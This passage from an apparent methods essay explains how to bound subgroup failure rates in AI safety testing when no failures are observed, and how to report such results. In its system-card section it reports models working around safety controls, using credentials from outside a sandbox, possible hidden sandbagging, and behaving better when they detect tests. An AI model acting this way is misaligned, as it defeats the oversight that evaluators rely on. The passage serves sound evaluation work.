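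Full Bayesian models avoid this breakdown because their priors keep the spread above zero. Luettgau and colleagues say their models give robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation and need no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything together. They tested these models on coding and reading questions and on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. None of the published examples is a safety test with a clean subgroup. In an all-clean test set, the data would not contradict the half-normal prior, and the model would treat the subgroups as nearly identical. The example's prior for the average is centred on a success rate of 50%, which is reasonable for a hard benchmark but odd for a rate of dangerous failures.

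*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up paper, compared four methods and found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that also accounts for clustering. Stable estimates are not enough to support a safety claim, though, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

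Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, address small subgroups with no errors and don't certify them. Their system answers a question only if the language model is confident enough. They arrange the questions in a tree, from the whole set down to subjects and levels of difficulty, and look for a confidence threshold for each group that keeps the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%. Each group gets its own exact bound with a Bonferroni correction. If a small group has no valid threshold, or a question doesn't meet it, the system tries the next larger group, and it declines to answer if the question meets no valid threshold.

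Salem and colleagues tested this on 1,172 school science questions. Compared with one overall threshold, the method reduced the small model Qwen3-4B's error rate among answered questions from 7.0% to 1.8%, but it also reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%. The method never exceeded the 10% limit in 500 trials. Using the rule of three, they say the true rate of exceeding the limit could still be as high as about 0.6%. The trials were random splits of the same questions, so this figure is more reliable for those questions than for new ones.

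The method removes groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples. Thirty examples without an error are enough for a 10% limit if there is no correction for multiple comparisons. With five groups in the tree, each tested at an error level of 1%, a group needs 44. A group with 30 examples and no errors would stay in the tree, but its bound would be 14.2%.

The fallback makes the system usable for small groups, but the guarantee then covers only the average error across all questions answered at the larger group's level, not the small group's own error rate. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which gives exact guarantees for separate and overlapping groups, also identifies the amount of calibration data in each group as a fundamental limit.

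### Outside evidence that subgroups are alike

Test results with no failures can't justify assuming that failure rates differ little between subgroups, so that assumption needs other evidence, such as a shared mechanism. If a system translates every message into English and passes it through one filter, a tester has some reason to expect similar failure rates across languages, apart from differences caused by translation errors.

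Training is a weaker kind of shared mechanism, because it may not have covered the subgroup. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of safety in Bengali, searched the 80,587 prompts in twelve open English safety-training datasets for 20 terms for harms rooted in Bengali culture. The only match was "dowry", in a prompt unrelated to Bangladesh. A model trained only on such data might refuse every prompt in its English tests and still have learned nothing about those harms.

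Results from earlier models can show how much subgroups differ, as long as those models failed often enough. Basu's transfer-informed betting also uses a related source dataset. Deciding which evidence carries over is difficult. Conservative Bayesian inference can use an older system's record if the new one is "no worse", but *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Attack success rates rose from 0.5% for Fable 5 to 15.7% for its successor, Fable 5.1, on criminal and economic harms, and from 0.6% to 11.3% on ethical and social harms.

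Even the weaker assumption that the spread in failure rates between subgroups carries over from one model to another isn't safe. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 18 times as often for child safety (5.15%) as for cybersecurity (0.28%), but only about four times as often on Fable 5.1. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested eight model releases, also found that the effect of adding images to a prompt varied by model.

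### Graded scores

A grader can also rate how harmful each response is instead of only passing or failing it. Even in a subgroup with no failures, responses may differ, since some refuse outright and others give away part of an answer. The biology study similarly modelled the furthest step each participant reached in a procedure, as well as whether they finished.

A common model for such ratings assumes that moving from one subgroup to another multiplies the odds of exceeding a grade by the same factor for every grade. Suppose 10% of English responses are at least partly harmful and 1% are failures. If 20% of Swahili responses are at least partly harmful, the odds are 2.25 times as high as in English, and the model predicts a Swahili failure rate of 2.2% even if no failure has been observed there.

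This would go wrong in the Bengali study. Among its 17 harm categories, self-harm had the lowest rate of harmful answers on a loose definition (40.9%), which would make it look the safest, but the highest rate on a strict one (25.9%). Models tended either to refuse completely or to give full instructions.

The definition of failure must also allow for near misses. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which compares attacks across languages, rates harm on a five-level scale but counts anything above the lowest level as a successful attack. In a subgroup with no failures by that definition, every response has the lowest rating, so the scale adds no information beyond the failure count.

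Adding grades can lower the limit on the failure rate without adding evidence. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. If such a prior is uniform over five grades and only the worst counts as failure, ten clean tests give a limit of 19.3%, compared with 23.8% for pass or fail. The limit is lower only because the prior's average failure rate is one in five instead of one in two.

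### Finding the spread at which a claim breaks

When outside evidence leaves the spread uncertain, the tester can calculate the limit for a range of spreads and report the spread at which the claim stops holding. In the example with ten languages and a tolerated rate of 1%, the limit for Swahili stays below 1% as long as the standard deviation across languages is less than about 1.4 times the average.

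An example makes that figure easier to judge. If a model fails ten times as often in one language as in each of nine others, the standard deviation of the failure rates is already 1.4 times their average. Given the gap between child safety and cybersecurity in Fable 5, such a pattern is hard to rule out. The claim about Swahili therefore needs either a specific reason to think that Swahili is not the exception or more Swahili tests. With 299 Swahili tests and no failures, the claim would need no assumption about the other languages.

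## Stating and checking a subgroup claim

A claim of "no failures in any language" can rest on one prompt per language or ten thousand. To decide whether to rely on it, a reader needs to know how many prompts were tested in each language and a few facts about how the tester arrived at those counts.

### What to report for each subgroup

Suppose a company tests its assistant in 20 languages. It draws 400 requests per language at random from its March traffic, and a grader finds no failures among the 8,000 responses. Before testing, the company set a tolerated failure rate of 1% and decided to make a claim only if all 20 languages had no failures. The table shows what it should publish for one language.

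| Item | Entry for Swahili | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Requests that a language detector classed as Swahili, from March traffic | The result may not cover messages that mix Swahili and English |
| When chosen | Before testing | The uncorrected bound is too low for a language that someone picked because it was clean |
| Unit | One request with one response | 400 responses could come from only 80 requests |
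| Tests | 400 | The bound depends on this number |
| Failures | 0 | A rounded "100% safe" can hide a failure |
| Upper bound | 0.75%, exact, one-sided 95% | It shows which failure rates the tests rule out |
| Subgroups examined | 20, all published | Any correction depends on this number |
| Correction | None, because the claim required all 20 to be clean | A reader can't tell otherwise whether the 20 bounds hold together |
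| Grader accuracy | Catches at least 80% of failures in Swahili | Dividing by 80% raises the bound to 0.93% |

Two of these items determine whether the claim holds. One failure in 400 is a success rate of 99.75%, which would appear as 100% in many tables. That failure would raise the bound to 1.18% even with a perfect grader, above the company's 1% target.

The other is what the company planned to publish. If it would have published the languages with no failures even after a failure in another language, it needs a Bonferroni correction for 20 languages, which raises the bound to 1.5%, or 1.9% after allowing for grader errors. Whether the 8,000 responses support the claim therefore depends on the plan. Readers can check the plan only if the company published it or deposited it with someone before testing began.

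### Three wordings of one result

| Wording | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|
| "The assistant is safe in all 20 languages." | It overclaims. One language could still have a failure rate of 0.9%, which is 9,000 failures in a million requests. |
| "We observed no failures in any language." | It is true but unusable, because it gives no number of tests. |
| "On requests like those in our March traffic, the assistant's failure rate is below 1% in each of 20 languages. We found no failures in 400 tests per language, using a grader that catches at least 80% of failures. The 20 statements hold together at 95% confidence." | The data support it, given the plan that the company fixed beforehand. |

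A subtler overclaim is to apply the bound for the whole test set to each subgroup. With no failures in 8,000 tests, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.037%, or 0.047% after allowing for grader error. Reporting this as "below 0.05% in 20 languages" suggests that the bound holds for each language, but it applies only to an even mix of all 20.

The phrase "requests like those in our March traffic" is easy to leave out, but it matters because test prompts can differ from real requests. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference may be acceptable for a claim about attacks, since the log samples ordinary use, but Kaur knows of no large public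 collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with. A claim based on such prompts should name the prompts and not mention "users".

### Kaur's audit of test suites and disclosures

Kaur examined eight evaluation suites and calculated the probability that a model with a given failure rate would complete a suite without failing. Size is the only property of the suite that affects this probability. The table gives the probability for five of the suites and for one of the seven equal categories in the SafetyBench subset.

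| Suite | Tests | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | under 0.001% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| One of its seven categories | 300 | 4.9% | 74.1% | 97.0% |

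At a failure rate of 0.1%, testing on the whole SafetyBench subset would find at least one failure 88% of the time, but testing on a single category would find one only 26% of the time.

The failure rates in these calculations are assumptions. Kaur took the main ones from published estimates, which are scarce for leading models, and describes them as defensible rather than authoritative. The suites measure different things. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts for testing whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. So the table shows what a test set of a given size could reveal, but doesn't rank the suites by quality.

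Showing that a failure rate has fallen takes far more data than showing that it is low. If the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%, XSTest has a 14.9% chance of detecting the difference and the SafetyBench subset has a 59.3% chance, according to Kaur's simulations. An 80% chance requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. A laboratory that runs 300 tests in a category without a failure can say that the failure rate there is below 1%, but it could rarely show that the rate has halved.

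Kaur proposes a 22-row reporting template that laboratories fill in for each harm category and each model. It has rows for the exact numbers of tests and failures, the unit, the number of responses per prompt, the exact bound, and a second bound that allows for related prompts. Several other rows cover how well the tests separate safe models from unsafe ones. The laboratory needs a positive control for these rows, meaning a model that it knows can produce the harm. If the tests seldom detect the harm in that model, a clean result for the new model is weak evidence that the new model is safe. Running the control in Swahili would also expose a grader that misses most Swahili failures.

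Another row gives the strength of evidence that the decision requires. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the tests must shift the odds toward "safe" by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes 915 clean tests if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, and 9,204 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. With the higher rates, 300 clean tests in a category shift the odds by a factor of only 4.5.

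In the last row, the laboratory states whether failures in the category may be too rare for a test set of any practical size to rule out. If so, it should name the other evidence it relies on.

Kaur says that a laboratory already holds all the data the template requires. This is plausible for the counts but doubtful for some other rows. Kaur concedes that estimating how often a procedure would flag an acceptable model is hard, and checking whether a model still refuses a reworded request requires more tests. The template also has no row for the number of categories examined or for a multiple-comparisons correction. Kaur wants laboratories to register their categories and decision criteria in advance, but someone reading one completed sheet couldn't tell whether the laboratory had filled in one sheet or a hundred.

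Kaur also reviewed nine public documents, dated from 2023 to May 2025, about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Together, the documents gave exact counts of both failures and tests for only one pass-or-fail harm rate. None described how far the tests depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it predates the current generation of models.

### What recent system cards report

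The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, divides results by type of harmful content, with six separate categories for users under 18. It also gives results, with 95% confidence intervals, for resistance to jailbreaks on biological, violent and cybersecurity requests. For tests with images, it reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on hate, but that the difference was not statistically significant. This gives little reassurance without the number of tests, because a rise from two failures in 100 prompts to six in 100 would not be significant either.

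On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the card that absent failures do not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also asked readers to weigh absent failures alongside the failures that remain, signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. The warning is right about settings that the tests left out. Where the tests sampled a setting at random, a reader can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate if the card gives the number of cases tested in that setting.

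Some of the most impressive figures in the card's text are given without counts. One example is that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override its higher-priority instructions. If every attempt has equal weight, a figure that rounds to 99.99% means at least one failure and at least 6,667 attempts. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.071% with one failure in 6,667 attempts, and 0.012% with 100 failures in a million. The percentage can't be used to bound the failure rate in a subgroup, because it doesn't show which attempts failed or how many there were in each language.

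OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't give the number of flags, which could be one for Astra and two for Sol, or 500 and 1,000. The upper bound on Astra's rate would be 0.009% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Zero flags would have given a bound of 0.0055% overall and 0.55% for a type of task that made up 1% of the total.

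Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states in its summary that monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. The summary doesn't give the number of completions monitored, but it includes enough information to calculate a rough minimum. Monitoring also found cases of the model working around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. "Cases" means at least two, so Anthropic monitored more than 20,000 completions.

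If Anthropic searched the same completions for sandbagging, finding no cases in 20,000 gives an upper bound of 0.015% on its rate. For a language that made up 1% of the completions, the bound is 1.5%. The real number of completions may be much larger, which would lower both bounds. But both assume that the monitor catches every case, and a model would try to hide sandbagging. Anthropic found this model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection. If the monitor caught one case in ten, the bounds would be 0.15% and 15%.

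The card's multilingual section has two benchmarks, but both measure capability, so high scores on them are no evidence about how the model handles dangerous requests in those languages.

Results for individual policy areas are often reported in words rather than numbers. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single harmful requests than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. On election integrity, it scored slightly lower, "within the margin of error". Readers can use these descriptions to decide which areas to examine, but can't calculate an error bound from them.

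The newest cards date from November 2026. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model is meant to stay inside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. That is about 56 failures, which gives an upper bound of about 3.9% on the overall failure rate. Without a breakdown by kind of scenario, all 56 could come from a single kind that made up 3.1% of the set and in which the model failed every time. Most scenarios had no solution except escape, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary work.

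Other parts of the Mythos 5.2 card do give exact counts. For example, 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise thought their task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed its next biology threshold. Without a clear threshold, readers can't tell from exact counts whether a result crosses it.

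Both November releases also show more signs of recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often included a suspicion of being tested than those of any other recent Claude model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its failure rate is lower in tests than in use, and running more of the same tests doesn't remove the difference.

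### Checking a published table

Take a table that lists Hindi as "100% safe, 150 prompts" among 20 languages, some of which had failures. The reader would accept a failure rate of 2%. The quickest order is to begin with whatever could end the inquiry soonest:

1. Find the number of tests in the subgroup. If there is none, the only route left is to divide the overall bound by the subgroup's share, which requires the overall counts and the share. Hindi has 150.
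2. Make sure that zero is a count. A "100%" rounded to a whole number can hide a failure once there are 200 tests or more, and "100.0%" can do so from 2,000. One failure in 150 would appear as 99%, so Hindi had none.
3. Identify the unit. If the 150 prompts came from a few templates, they count for less than 150 independent tests.
4. Calculate the bound and compare it with the tolerated rate. For Hindi it is 1.98%, just low enough. Had it been too high, the reader could stop, because the remaining steps can only raise it.
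5. Find out how many subgroups the tester examined and what would have happened to a language with failures. If the publisher uses the table to announce which languages are safe, the correction for 20 languages raises Hindi's bound to 3.9%.
6. Divide by the share of failures that the grader catches in that subgroup. At 76%, the uncorrected bound for Hindi is already 2.6%.
7. Compare the source of the prompts with the use that the claim is about.

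The publisher then has three options, similar to the certify, report or refuse scheme that Li and Yu applied to medical images. It can certify the claim if the final bound is no higher than a tolerated rate fixed before testing and the tests came from the kind of use the claim describes.

Hindi doesn't qualify, but its result is still worth reporting as descriptive: "0 failures in 150 prompts; upper bound 1.98% for Hindi alone, 3.9% with a correction for 20 languages, before allowing for missed failures." Printing the bound beside the zero guards against readers taking the zero as proof of safety, a risk that may lead some publishers to leave out such results.

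The publisher should withhold the claim when the tests provide no evidence about it. This is the case if the subgroup had no tests, if nobody has checked that the grader can recognise a failure in that language, or if someone assembled the subgroup after seeing which tests failed. The publisher should still print the row and give the reason. For a language with no tests, the entry would be "not tested, upper bound 100%".
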